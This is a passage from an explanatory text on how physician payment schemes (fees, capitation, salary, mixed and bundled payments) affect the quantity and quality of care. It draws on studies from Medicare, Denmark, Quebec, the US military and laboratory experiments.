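Jacobson and Newhouse attribute the difference to how much of a doctor's income depends on the fees that change. The model of income and substitution effects supports this. Let *s* be the share of a doctor's income that comes from the affected services, and let *g* again measure how quickly extra money becomes more valuable to her as she becomes poorer. If the profit on those services falls by 1 percent, her income falls by *s* percent, and an extra dollar becomes about *g* × *s* percent more valuable to her. But each service also earns her 1 percent less, so she has more reason to induce demand for it only if *g* × *s* is greater than 1.

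With *g* = 2, a doctor provides more of a service after a fee cut if it brings in over half of her income, and less if it brings in under half. Chemotherapy for Medicare patients is a major source of income for most cancer doctors, so their total use of it could rise after a cut. They could still abandon the drugs that had become unprofitable, because any one drug brings in much less of their income. The private market for the services that Clemens and Gottlieb studied is more than twice as large as Medicare's, so Medicare fees probably provide less than a third of a typical doctor's income from them. With *g* = 2, a rise in those fees should increase care, as Clemens and Gottlieb found. Medicaid's caesarean fees, which affect an even smaller share of income, had the same kind of effect.

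The effect of a fee change also depends on whether other fees change, because a doctor who loses money on one service can provide more of another. Medicare cut its fee for cataract operations by 17.4 percent between 1992 and 1994. Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on Cataract Surgeries* (2010) quotes the finding of Mitchell, Hadley and Gaskin (2002) that a 10 percent cut led eye surgeons to provide about 5 percent more of their other services. A payer that counted only cataract operations would therefore overestimate its savings from the cut.

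Time may explain some of the remaining difference. A doctor who loses income can book more appointments within weeks, but she needs longer to buy a scanner or learn a new procedure. If lower fees discourage such investments, volume could rise at first and fall later. Earlier researchers had reported that volume rose after fee cuts. Clemens and Gottlieb did not find this increase, and they suggest that investment may be why. But they also estimate that care moved in the same direction as fees in the first two years, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small movement the other way.

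None of this explains the Colorado result very well. Clemens and Gottlieb describe the 1976 reform as similar to the one they studied, since it also merged payment regions and affected Medicare fees in general, yet Rice found the opposite response. Care may already have been growing faster in Denver for other reasons, and Rice may have attributed that growth to the fee cut.

Doctors may also respond differently to losses and gains. Nguyen and Derrick found a response only among practices that had lost money, as one would expect if doctors try to maintain their usual income. Clemens and Gottlieb tested whether fee cuts and fee increases had different effects, but their data were too imprecise to tell. They also could not determine what happened to privately insured patients, so doctors may have given Medicare patients more care partly by giving others less.

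### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

In 2026 Medicare made an "efficiency adjustment" that reduced the number of payment units it assigns to procedures. It reasoned that doctors have become more productive, so each procedure takes less work than before. If so, the old fees had become more profitable over time, and the adjustment removes some of that profit.

In *Medicare's 'efficiency' cut will reduce access, not costs* (Medical Economics, 2026), Sally Pipes and Mike Koriwchak oppose the change, writing that payment for most doctors' services will effectively fall by 2.5 percent and that doctors in some specialties will lose as much as 20 percent. However, Congress raised the payment per unit by 2.5 percent for the same year, so a doctor whose units fell by 2.5 percent would receive almost the same fee as before, and only those with larger reductions would lose much.

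The earlier studies imply very different savings from a fee cut. Suppose Medicare spends $100 on a group of services and cuts their fees by 2.5 percent.

| Doctors' response | Medicare's spending afterwards |
|---|---|
| No change in care | $97.50 |
| Recoup 40 percent of the loss, as in Nguyen and Derrick's study | $98.50 |
| Recoup 70 percent, as Yip's surgeons did | $99.25 |
| Provide 1.5 percent less care for each 1 percent cut, as Clemens and Gottlieb's long-run estimate implies | About $94 |

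When Medicare introduced its national fee schedule, it assumed that doctors who lost money would recoup half of it, which would leave spending at $98.75. This assumption will not hold for every doctor. Specialists who earn most of their income from procedures with large fee cuts are the most likely to increase volume, while doctors who depend less on those procedures may turn to other work.

Pipes and Koriwchak also argue that the policy discourages doctors from becoming more efficient. A doctor who pays for an AI tool that reduces her paperwork may find that Medicare later lowers her fees because she works faster. Clemens and Gottlieb's evidence on scanners gives this argument some support, since it suggests that doctors' investments respond to Medicare's fees. But one practice would barely affect an adjustment based on the productivity of doctors in general, and it would still save time.

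### Did the extra care help?

We cannot tell from the amount of care a patient receives whether she needed it. Suppose a change in pay leads a doctor to provide two more services in the earlier example, where the patient's benefit peaks at ten. The extra services help her if she was receiving eight, but leave her worse off if she was already receiving ten.

| Services before and after | Change in the patient's benefit | Cost of the extra care |
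|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | +$80 | $60 |
| 7 to 9 | +$40 | $60 |
| 11 to 13 | −$40 | $60 |

The doctor responds to pay in the same way in both cases, but increasing services from five to seven corrects undertreatment, while increasing them from eleven to thirteen harms the patient.

Jacobson, Chang and colleagues (2017) found that the increase in chemotherapy for lung cancer after the 2005 payment cut extended patients' median life expectancy by about 18 percent. If so, doctors had previously withheld chemotherapy from some patients who would have benefited. They may have been content with their incomes and unwilling to take on frail patients who needed a lot of attention, until the cut gave them a reason to work more. If these doctors misled any patients, they did so before the cut, by talking them out of treatment that would have helped.

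Doctors increased chemotherapy more where many practices competed, but survival improved more where a few practices dominated. This is consistent with doctors withholding treatment, since a patient turned away by one practice has fewer alternatives where there are few practices.

Still, 18 percent is a surprisingly large effect. Only 2.4 more patients in every 100 received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis, which could hardly raise median survival for the whole group by that much. The estimate may describe mainly the patients whose treatment changed, or the switch to other drugs may have contributed. Patients also care about more than living longer, because chemotherapy can make their remaining months much harder.

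Clemens and Gottlieb looked for health effects among about 800,000 people with heart disease. A 1 percent rise in fees brought these patients about 0.9 percent more care. The estimated effect on the share who died within four years was a fall of about 0.06 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.14 points to a rise of 0.02. Slightly more of them entered hospital with a heart attack, perhaps only because patients who see doctors more often are also more likely to go to hospital.

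The average may hide both benefit and harm. Deaths fell among patients aged 65 to 74 and, if anything, rose among older patients, who seem to have received more of the extra care. Many of the procedures whose use changed most with fees also have benefits that death rates cannot measure, such as the sight restored by a successful cataract operation.

Clemens and Gottlieb found that where fees rose, patients with back pain had more office visits and physiotherapy, which carry little risk. They found no clear increase in spinal injections or surgery, which are riskier. Doctors may be willing to add low-risk care for a little more money but not riskier care, though the estimates for surgery and injections are too imprecise to be sure.

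### Can a better test make overtreatment worse?

Howard, Hockenberry and David (2019), in *Physicians’ Financial Incentives to Personalize Medicine*, argue that an imperfect genetic test or diagnostic algorithm can increase overtreatment when treatment pays well, even if doctors overtreat partly because they cannot tell who will benefit. In their model, a test shows which patients are more likely to benefit but does not settle who should be treated. The doctor then finds it easier to push the treatment on patients with a promising result and harder to push it on the others.

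Suppose the doctor has equal numbers of both kinds of patient, and the profit from persuading one more patient in 100 makes up for 12 units of discomfort. Among likely beneficiaries, the discomfort of persuading one more patient in 100 rises by 1 unit each time, so she stops at 12. Among the others it rises by 3 units each time, so she stops at 4. On average she persuades 8 patients in 100 to accept treatment. Without the test she has to approach both groups in the same way. The discomfort then rises by an average of 2 units each time, so she stops at 6. The test therefore spares some of the patients least likely to benefit but increases unnecessary treatment overall.

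This result depends on the assumption that the doctor's discomfort rises faster when she persuades patients who are less likely to benefit. Howard and colleagues could not test directly whether a new test raises treatment rates, so they studied the effect of something doctors always know about a breast cancer patient, which breast contains the tumour. Radiotherapy on the left side is more likely to damage the heart, so women with left-sided tumours have more to gain from intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), which aims the beam more precisely. Even for them, its value is usually doubtful. In trials it reduced skin problems but did not improve survival. It cost Medicare $6,000 to $8,000 more per patient than conventional radiotherapy.

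Doctors who own a freestanding clinic share in the profits from intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), while those in hospital clinics do not. One study compared 23,123 Medicare patients who had radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery.

| Share of patients who received IMRT | Freestanding clinics | Hospital clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour in the left breast | 35.1% | 15.3% |
| Tumour in the right breast | 26.1% | 8.5% |

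In both freestanding and hospital clinics, doctors used IMRT more for women with left-sided tumours, who were more likely to benefit from it. But women with right-sided tumours in freestanding clinics were more likely to receive IMRT than women with left-sided tumours in hospital clinics. The model also predicts that financial incentives will affect treatment more among likely beneficiaries. The gap in IMRT use between the two kinds of clinic was 2.1 percentage points larger for left-sided tumours, but this difference was not statistically significant.

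Doctors who sincerely believe in IMRT might be more likely to buy a stake in a clinic, so the researchers compared how 78 doctors who worked in both settings treated patients in each. They were 12 percentage points more likely to use IMRT in the freestanding clinics. Their general opinion of the technique cannot explain that difference, although the clinics' own policies might.

Howard and colleagues conclude that requiring doctors to perform a test may not be enough to reduce overtreatment. The payer would also have to make coverage depend on the result and enforce that rule.

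## Do capitation and salary stop overtreatment, and what do they cause instead?

Capitation and salary remove the profit from an extra service, whether or not the patient needs it. Comparing doctors under different schemes is harder than studying a fee change, because doctors often choose how they are paid. A surgeon who likes to operate may look for work that pays a fee for each operation, while one who is more inclined to wait may prefer a salary. The best evidence therefore comes from cases in which someone else chose the scheme.

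### Trials in children's medicine

Gerald Hickson and colleagues (1987) ran a trial in a clinic where trainee paediatricians looked after their own lists of children. They randomly assigned 18 trainees to receive either a fee for each visit or a salary, and followed them for nine months. Trainees on fees scheduled 3.69 visits per child, compared with 2.83 for those on salary. Families missed some appointments, so children seen by trainees on fees made 2.70 visits, about 22 percent more than the 2.21 made by children seen by trainees on salary.

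Almost all of the extra visits were check-ups for healthy children. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a recommended schedule for these, so the researchers could judge whether the visits were worthwhile. Trainees paid by fees missed fewer of the recommended visits than those on salary, but they also scheduled more visits beyond the recommended number. Salary therefore reduced both useful and unnecessary care. Children whose doctors were on salary also made more emergency visits, 0.22 per child compared with 0.12.

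Self-selection cannot explain these differences, but with only 18 doctors, chance could easily have put more of the diligent ones in one group. The doctors were also trainees, who have no practice to keep in business.

A second trial, by Stephen Davidson and colleagues (1992), compared fees with capitation among doctors who treated children on Medicaid. Doctors paid high fees saw the children more often than doctors on capitation did. According to a table by Healthcare Economist, the doctors on capitation also used fewer specialist and hospital services, and their patients were less likely to make the recommended number of visits.

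But fixed payment does not always reduce care. Valdez, Ware and Manning (1989) reported on an American experiment that assigned some children to an HMO, which received a fixed payment for all their care, and others to fee-for-service plans. Total spending on the two groups did not differ. Children in fee-for-service plans that charged families part of the cost had fewer medical contacts and less preventive care than children in the HMO. Charges to patients can evidently outweigh the incentive that fees give doctors to provide more care. Mothers in the plans with charges still rated their children's health better, and physical measures such as eyesight did not differ significantly.

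### When general practitioners gained fees

Until October 1987, general practitioners in the city of Copenhagen received only capitation, while those in the surrounding county received a mix of capitation and fees. The city then adopted a mix too, with roughly half of the payment from each source. Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues (1990), in *Changing remuneration systems*, analysed records from 71 city doctors for one week before the reform and two weeks after it, with the county's doctors as a comparison group. In the table, 100 represents each group's rate per 1,000 patients before the reform.

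| Activity | City, March 1988 | City, November 1988 | County, March 1988 | County, November 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts with patients | 111.7 | 104.2 | 106.0 | 104.0 |
| Diagnostic services with a new fee | 138.1 | 159.5 | 105.3 | 107.6 |
| Treatments with a new fee | 194.6 | 194.8 | 106.0 | 115.0 |

By November 1988 the city's doctors had no more contact with patients than expected from the county's trend. But they performed about 48 percent more of the diagnostic services that now earned a fee, and about 69 percent more of the treatments. They also sent 23 percent fewer patients to specialists and 32 percent fewer to hospitals than before the reform.

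The fall in referrals suggests that doctors on capitation had been referring patients they could have treated themselves. Some of the extra treatments therefore replaced care elsewhere, and total care may have risen much less than the table suggests. Doctors may also have recorded treatments more carefully once they were paid for each one.

The reform covered the whole city, so doctors could not choose the scheme that suited them. But only 130 of the 265 city doctors agreed to take part in the study, and those who refused may have responded differently to the reform.

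Krasnik and colleagues thought a target income helped to explain the results, since doctors did not seem to maximise their earnings. But doctors continued to provide the services with new fees at the higher level, which would also happen if they found them worth providing at the new price. The increase varied by service, and Flierman and Groenewegen (1992), in *Introducing fees for services with professional uncertainty*, proposed that it depended on how uncertain doctors were about when to use each one.

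Before 2006, Dutch general practitioners received capitation for patients with social insurance and fees for patients with private insurance. A reform that year introduced a mix of capitation and fees for all patients. *Moral hazard and supplier-induced demand* (van Dijk, van den Berg and colleagues, 2013) used the records of 35,336 patients in 32 practices to compare how often the two groups saw a doctor within the same practices between 2005 and 2007. It separated contacts that patients initiated from those that doctors initiated.

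Doctor-initiated contacts increased more among socially insured patients, for whom doctors had begun to earn fees, than among privately insured patients. The difference was clearest at ages 25 to 54. Self-selection is unlikely to explain it, because the government changed the payment for all practices. But doctors' pay for privately insured patients moved towards capitation at the same time, so the result does not isolate the effect of adding fees. Van Dijk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of supplier-induced demand, but patients may have needed the extra contacts.

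Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has examined this research more than once. In its 2000 review of how primary care doctors respond to payment, Toby Gosden and colleagues found only four studies strong enough to include, covering 640 doctors and more than 6,400 patients. These were the two trials in children's medicine, the Copenhagen study, and a Canadian study by Hutchison and colleagues that found no difference in hospital use between capitation and fees. Gosden and colleagues concluded that some evidence showed that payment affects doctors' behaviour, but that nobody knew how far the findings applied elsewhere.

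In a 2021 Cochrane review of 27 studies of outpatient care, Jia and colleagues concluded with moderate certainty that higher fees increase the quantity of care. They rated the evidence on patients' health as very low certainty, so the studies cannot establish whether changes in doctors' pay leave patients better or worse off.

### Salaried surgeons in the American military

The American military insures its members, retired members and their families. Some see salaried doctors in military hospitals, and others see private doctors who charge the insurance a fee for each service. Nguyen, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Provider-induced demand in the treatment of carotid artery stenosis*, studied 10,579 of these patients who had a narrowed artery in the neck. Doctors can treat the condition with drugs, or open the artery with surgery or a stent. After they adjusted for patients' characteristics,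 the odds of having surgery or a stent were 63 percent higher with private doctors. For example, if 8 percent of patients in military hospitals had one of these procedures, about 12 percent of similar patients in private care would have one.

Patients seen outside military hospitals had 53 percent higher odds of a procedure if they had no symptoms, and about twice the odds if they did. Patients with symptoms generally have more to gain from a procedure, so part of the gap may reflect undertreatment in military hospitals rather than overtreatment outside them.

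These surgeons chose their jobs, so those who joined the military may differ from the others in training and in enthusiasm for surgery. Patients could differ too, because a military hospital without the right surgeon may send people who need an operation to a private one. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that appear in the records.

*Is there variation in procedural utilization* found a similar gap in back surgery. Private surgeons joined vertebrae together, a more intensive kind of operation, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent in military hospitals. After adjustment, the odds of this operation were 2.6 times as high with private surgeons for patients with a slipped disc, but no different for patients with a slipped vertebra, for whom it is a more accepted treatment. This pattern fits financial inducement better than a general preference for larger operations,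 although private surgeons may sincerely disagree with military surgeons about how to treat slipped discs.

In *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems*, Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues (2025) tried to identify unnecessary operations directly. They examined 304,908 joint operations performed between 2016 and 2023, and classified an operation as low-value mainly by its type, the patient's age and whether the surgeon did anything else to the joint at the same time. By this standard, 20 percent of operations in military hospitals were low-value, compared with 35 percent in private care.

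Much of that gap reflects differences between the patients. The odds of low-value surgery were about 2.2 times as high in private care before adjustment, but only 1.41 times as high after it. Given the 20 percent rate in military hospitals, the adjusted odds would mean a rate of about 26 percent in private care instead of 35 percent.

The results also varied by procedure. The following figures exclude active-duty members, who may accept a doubtful operation to continue their careers.

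| Operation | Low-value share, salaried surgeons | Low-value share, surgeons on fees | Adjusted odds with fees compared with salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing bone at the top of the shoulder | 16% | 24% | 1.70 |
| Repairing shoulder tendons | 19% | 33% | 2.03 |
| Trimming torn knee cartilage | 60% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Keyhole surgery on the ankle | 26% | 21% | 0.60 |
| Keyhole surgery on the wrist | 28% | 29% | 0.73, not statistically significant |

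Most of the knee cartilage operations that salaried surgeons performed were low-value, although the surgeons earned nothing extra for them. Habit, a sincere belief in the operation or a wish to keep up their skills could explain this. The study includes only patients who had surgery, so it cannot show how many people in each system avoided an operation.

The odds of low-value surgery fell by 22 percent in military hospitals but only 7 percent in private care. The military's surgeons were on salary throughout, so a change in how they were paid cannot explain the improvement. Schoenfeld and colleagues point to centralised management and a long effort to reduce wasteful care.

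Studies outside the military also find more treatment when doctors are paid by fee. *Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk* reports that nearly three-quarters of low-risk patients in Alberta who saw cardiologists paid by fee had heart imaging, compared with a quarter of all low-risk patients in the study. Patients of salaried cardiologists were significantly less likely to have it. But the researchers did not know patients' symptoms, and patients with more worrying symptoms may have gone to the cardiologists paid by fee.

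*The effect of physician remuneration on regional variation in hospital treatments* reduces the problem of self-selection by following Dutch regions as doctors and clinics came and went and some hospitals changed how they paid doctors. When patients' use of fee-paid rather than salaried doctors rose by 1 percent, cataract treatments rose by about 0.27 percent. Doctors in private clinics treated more varicose veins than hospital doctors who were also paid fees, perhaps because doctors who care more about income choose to work in private clinics.

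### Capitation in Ontario and Denmark

In Ontario, family doctors can join groups that pay mostly by fee or mostly by capitation. Michael Hong and colleagues compared the two between 2012 and 2017. According to Sohal, in *Research reveals physician payment methods influence health-care delivery and ED visits*, doctors in the capitation groups provided 14 percent fewer services per patient each year, and 27 percent fewer outside normal hours. Their patients made more emergency visits for both urgent and less urgent problems, so some of the care probably moved to hospitals.

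Patients with two or more chronic diseases, however, made fewer urgent and very urgent emergency visits if their doctor was on capitation. Better prevention might explain this, since a practice with a fixed income benefits if its patients stay well. But doctors chose which group to join, and capitation is more attractive to a doctor whose patients need little care. If these doctors' patients had milder chronic diseases, they would have fewer emergencies even with identical treatment. The statistical methods used to allow for such differences could not rule them out as random assignment would.

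Denmark moved its general practitioners towards capitation for a single disease. From 2018, a practice that enrolled a patient with type 2 diabetes received 2,045 kroner a year, about $280, instead of a fee for each visit, phone call or email. The payment covered all contacts with that patient, including those unrelated to diabetes. It was larger than the average fees it replaced, so the typical practice did not lose income.

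Healthcare Economist's *How does changing capitation share impact service provision in mixed reimbursement environments?* summarises a study of this reform by Skovsgaard and colleagues (2023). The study compared the change in care after a patient's annual diabetes check in 2018 and 2019 with the change after the same check in 2015 and 2016. Contacts fell by about 2 percent relative to their earlier level. Recommended extra services fell by more, including drops of 5.4 percent in blood tests and 4.2 percent in flu vaccinations.

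Doctors still received separate fees for those extras. The researchers suggest that practices replaced some visits with phone calls and emails, which don't allow anyone to take blood or give an injection. A payer that removes the fee for visits can therefore get less of a recommended service that doctors usually provide during them, even if it keeps the fee for that service.

The comparison with earlier years removes constant differences between practices. It would still be misleading if practices began by enrolling patients whose need for visits was about to fall. The use of cholesterol drugs, which the reform should not have affected, did not change, so a general decline in care is less likely.

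### Experiments in which the best treatment is known

Laboratory experiments can avoid both self-selection and uncertainty about what the patient needs. *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) randomly assigned 42 medical students to fees or capitation. Each student acted as a doctor and chose how many services, from 0 to 10, to provide to each of 15 imaginary patients. A screen showed how much each choice would earn the student and benefit the patient.

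The benefit was real money, which the researchers donated to a charity that performed cataract operations in Zimbabwe. A participant went with them to post the cheque. The donations came to about €274, enough for nine operations, and the students earned about €7 each.

*Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care* (Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 20 practising doctors, 44 medical students and 43 other students. The two payment schemes were designed as mirror images. A doctor on fees earned 2 points per service, a doctor on capitation received 10 points per patient, and under both schemes *q* services cost the doctor *q*²/10 points.

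If a patient needs three services, a doctor paid a fee for each service makes 5.1 points by providing three and 10 by providing ten, so overtreatment nearly doubles her profit. If the patient needs seven, she already makes 9.1 points from the right treatment and would gain only 0.9 by providing ten. Under capitation, she profits from undertreatment instead, and more so when the patient needs more services. She makes 10 points by providing nothing, compared with 9.1 for giving the right treatment to the patient who needs three services and 5.1 for the patient who needs seven.

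The participants' choices followed these incentives. The averages for the second experiment combine its overall results with its estimated differences between patients.

| Best number of services | Fees, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues | Capitation, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues | Fees, Brosig-Koch and colleagues | Capitation, Brosig-Koch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (mild illness) | 6.0 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
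| 5 (moderate illness) | 6.7 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 7 (severe illness) | 7.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

Fees led to the most overtreatment of patients with mild illness, and capitation led to the most undertreatment of those with severe illness. In the first experiment, patients with mild illness lost 15 percent of their possible benefit under fees and 7 percent under capitation. Patients with severe illness lost 6 percent under fees and 17 percent under capitation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

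In both experiments, the average loss across all patients was similar under the two schemes. A study that measured only average health could therefore find no difference even if capitation helped healthy patients and hurt sick ones.

Money did not fully determine the participants' choices. No student in the first experiment always chose the most profitable treatment, and six of the 42 always chose the best one for the patient. In the second experiment, practising doctors paid by fee stayed closer to the best treatment than students did, but under capitation there was no such difference. Only ten practising doctors took part under each scheme, so this comparison is uncertain.

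Participants knew which treatment was best, so those who chose another did so knowingly, which field studies cannot establish. But the imaginary patients accepted whatever they received, so participants did not have to persuade or deceive anyone face to face, and the sums at stake were small.

In practice, doctors are often unsure which treatment is best, which can lead to overtreatment even without a financial incentive. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, asked 120 Chinese medical students to choose medicines for patients described in examination questions. Each question had one correct medicine, but students could choose two. One group received the same pay whatever they chose, another earned more for choosing two, and a third earned most for choosing only the correct one. As in the other experiments, a charity received more money when the imaginary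 patients got better treatment.

Wang and colleagues counted every choice of two medicines as overtreatment and attributed 57 percent of it to money. The rest came from other causes, such as doubt about the diagnosis. But some of these choices were sensible. A second medicine added 4 yuan to the donation if it was correct and subtracted 2 yuan if it was wrong. If it had a chance *p* of being correct, its average effect was 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, yuan. So a student who cared only about patients should have added a second medicine whenever its chance of being correct exceeded one in three.

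Advice from the language model GPT-4, which was right about 74 percent of the time, reduced overtreatment in all three groups. The largest reduction, 62 percent, came in the group paid according to the patient's benefit. Fixed pay removes the profit from needless prescriptions but doesn't help doctors choose the correct medicine. With fixed pay, the advice raised the share of answers that included the correct medicine by 37 percent.

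### Less effort, and problems for someone else

A doctor with a fixed income can also save time or money by working less. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite Gaynor and Gertler (1995), who found that doctors in American group practices saw fewer patients each week when their pay moved from fees towards capitation. This might be an improvement for patients if doctors used the time for longer visits, but probably not if they worked shorter hours.

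Doctors can also save effort by referring patients, which can be hard to tell from good judgement. In Norway, Iversen and Lurås (2000) found that general practitioners referred more patients when capitation replaced a fixed practice allowance and their fees for each service fell. The lower fees may have caused this as much as the capitation did. As in Copenhagen, the family doctor's own costs fell while specialists had more work. A payer that looked only at family doctors' costs would mistake this for a saving.

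If the fixed payment also covers hospital care, the doctor has less reason to refer patients, but she may try to increase the payment. Britain once let general practices hold a budget for some of their patients' hospital care and keep any surplus for the practice. Practices that used hospitals more before joining the scheme got larger budgets. Croxson and colleagues (2001) found that doctors increased their use of hospitals before they joined and reduced it afterwards.

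Paying more for sicker patients only partly prevents patient selection. Denmark's additional payment for each patient with diabetes reduces the incentive to avoid them as a group. But a practice receives the same amount for someone whose diabetes is easy to control as for someone with frequent complications, so the first patient is still more profitable. Adjusting payments in more detail would narrow that difference, but it would also reward doctors for recording additional diagnoses.

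The laboratory experiments could not detect patient selection because every participant treated the same patients. In field studies, patients differ between practices, but the reason is hard to identify. A practice on capitation may have healthier patients because it avoided sick ones, or because doctors with healthy patients chose capitation, so the difference does not show that capitation improved patients' health.

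### Quebec's daily rate

Most health systems now combine several kinds of payment. *International developments in revenues and incomes of general practitioners* found that none of the eight countries it examined still relied on a single method in 2010. Ellis and McGuire's model supports mixed payment.

In October 1999, Quebec offered its hospital specialists a mixture of salary and fees: 300 Canadian dollars for each half-day in hospital, plus an average of 41 percent of the usual fee for each service. A department could switch only if all its doctors agreed. According to *Healthcare Quality by Specialists under a Mixed Compensation System* (Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan, 2023), the government hoped to reduce unnecessary services, compensate specialists whose work was slow, and give doctors time to provide better care.

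The terms predictably affected who joined. If a doctor's services in a half-day would bring *F* dollars under the old fees, she would receive 300 + 0.41*F* under the new scheme, so she gains only if *F* is below about $508. Paediatricians often need extra time with children and their families, and 74 percent of them were in the scheme in 2021, compared with 46 percent of all specialists.

Two earlier studies cited by Echevin and colleagues found that specialists provided about 5 or 6 percent fewer clinical services after joining. One of these, by Dumont and colleagues (2008), found that specialists spent 3.8 percent more time on each service and 7.9 percent more on teaching and administration. This might be the improvement the government wanted.

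But the patients did not seem to benefit. Echevin and colleagues followed about 320,000 patients in 143 hospitals between 1996 and 2016, and compared departments that joined with those that did not. Patients in the departments that joined stayed in hospital 0.75 days longer on average. Their risk of returning within 30 days with the same diagnosis was 17.8 percent higher, and their risk of dying at home within a year of discharge was 6.2 percent higher. The risk of dying in hospital did not change significantly.

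If the scheme caused these results, the doctors must have cut some services that patients needed or provided others less carefully. The extra time per service would then be a poor measure of quality. An earlier study of a single Quebec hospital found longer stays but no general rise in readmissions, so the evidence is not entirely consistent.

Self-selection is a serious concern because departments voted to join. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between hospitals and specialties, and in some analyses for patients' diagnoses and other illnesses. But a daily rate makes time-consuming patients less costly for a doctor to accept. If departments took sicker patients after they joined, readmissions and deaths could rise even if the care was just as good. This would be the opposite of the patient selection economists expect under capitation.

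Patients in Quebec pay nothing for this care and often wait a long time for it, so waits can grow when specialists provide fewer services. Echevin and colleagues note that paying doctors a fee for each service can shorten waits but may encourage them to hurry. Waiting lists also weaken the case that Quebec's specialists were inducing much demand before the reform, because a doctor with a long queue has little need to persuade patients to accept more care.

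### The same doctors under two contracts

One way to limit self-selection is to study doctors who work under two schemes at once. More than half of people in Medicare choose a private plan through the Medicare Advantage programme. Some of these plans pay doctors' groups a fee for each service. Others make the group bear most or all of the financial risk of its patients' care, so it keeps any surplus and covers any loss. Many groups have both kinds of contract.

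*Medicare Risk Arrangement and Use and Outcomes Among Physician Groups* (Cohen, Vabson and colleagues, 2025) compared patients under the two kinds of contract within the same 17 groups. The data covered 15,488 primary care doctors and about 5.3 million patient-years between 2016 and 2019. After adjustment for age, recorded illnesses and other factors, patients under risk-bearing contracts did better on 18 of 20 measures.

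| Share of patients each year | Risk-bearing contract | Fee contract |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital for acute care | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Visited an emergency department | 27.5% | 30.1% |
| Took a high-risk drug | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Saw a doctor in the office | 98.4% | 98.5% |

The groups do not seem to have saved money by refusing to see patients, since almost everyone visited a doctor under both contracts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that risk-bearing contracts encourage groups to invest in prevention and in staff who help people with chronic diseases. This differs from the undertreatment in the laboratory, perhaps because the groups' contracts usually covered hospital care. A group that neglects a patient may then have to pay for her admission, whereas the imaginary doctors on capitation paid nothing when undertreatment harmed their patients.

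Optum, a health company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. Others worked for America's Physician Groups, an association whose members include many groups with risk-bearing contracts. According to the paper, the funder had no role in the research, but people with an interest in such contracts designed the study and wrote it up. The 17 groups also volunteered their data, so they may have been unusually good at managing financial risk.

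Using the same groups removes many differences between doctors, but not between patients. People choose their own insurance plans, and 99 percent of patients under risk-bearing contracts were in HMO-type plans, compared with 77 percent of the others. The researchers adjusted for plan type and recorded illnesses, but patients may still have differed in unrecorded ways. Groups that bear risk can also have a reason to record more diagnoses, which would make their results look better after adjustment. When the researchers used a newer scoring system designed to limit this problem, the differences in results shrank but remained.

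Most of the 20 measures count admissions or emergency visits, which a risk-bearing group has a financial reason to prevent. An avoided admission may reflect good care at home or a failure to send a patient to hospital who needed to go. The lower readmission rate and safer use of drugs make good care the more likely explanation. But the study did not measure deaths or patients' daily functioning as outcomes, so it cannot rule out that the few most seriously ill patients were undertreated.

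## Does paying for whole episodes or for results work better?

A payer that uses bundled payments has to decide which costs each episode includes. Suppose a hospital replaces a woman's hip. It must decide when to discharge her and whether to send her home with visits from a physiotherapist or to a nursing facility, which costs $6,000 more. In this invented example, the hospital makes $2,000 on a typical patient under every payment scheme.

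| Hospital's decision | Fee for each service | Fixed payment for the stay | Bundle that includes the 90 days after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her one more day | +$200 | −$800 | −$800 |
| Send her to a nursing facility instead of home | $0 | $0 | −$6,000 |
| Operate on one more typical patient | +$2,000 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |

A fixed payment for a hospital stay gives the hospital a reason to discharge a patient early, and the insurer pays separately for any nursing facility care that follows. Under a longer bundle that includes this care, the hospital bears that cost too. Neither scheme discourages unnecessary operations.

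### Medicare's payment per hospital stay

Medicare began to pay hospitals a fixed amount per stay in October 1983. Katherine Kahn and colleagues (1990) at RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the records of 14,012 patients who entered hospital with one of five serious conditions, either before the change or a few years later. They found that the average stay was 24 percent shorter after the change. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how sick they were, fell from 16.5 to 15.4 percent.

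But hospitals also sent more people home too early. Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues (1990), who worked on the same project, found that the share of patients sent home medically unstable rose from 10 to 15 percent. Unstable patients were more likely to die within 90 days. Medicare changed its payments almost everywhere at once, so the researchers had no comparison group. Medicine was improving in those years, and deaths might have fallen further if hospitals had kept some patients longer.

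Medicare still pays this way. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, explains in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) that the single payment for a case depends on the diagnosis, its severity and the treatment. A hospital can therefore earn more by operating on a patient than by treating her with drugs, just as caesareans still paid more under Yong'an's fixed prices.

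### A randomised test of joint-replacement bundles

In 2016 Medicare extended the fixed payment for hip and knee replacements beyond the hospital stay. *Association of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* describes the new bundle, which included care during the 90 days after surgery and was mandatory for hospitals in randomly selected areas. Medicare still paid each provider as usual, then compared the total with a target price. A hospital could earn a bonus if its patients cost less than the target and, after the first year, could owe a penalty if they cost more.

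Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) studied the first year of bundled payments. In the comparison areas, 33.7 percent of patients went from hospital to a nursing facility or similar institution. The share was 2.9 percentage points lower where hospitals received bundled payments. Total Medicare spending per patient was $453, or about 2 percent, lower there, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Complications, emergency visits and readmissions did not change significantly.

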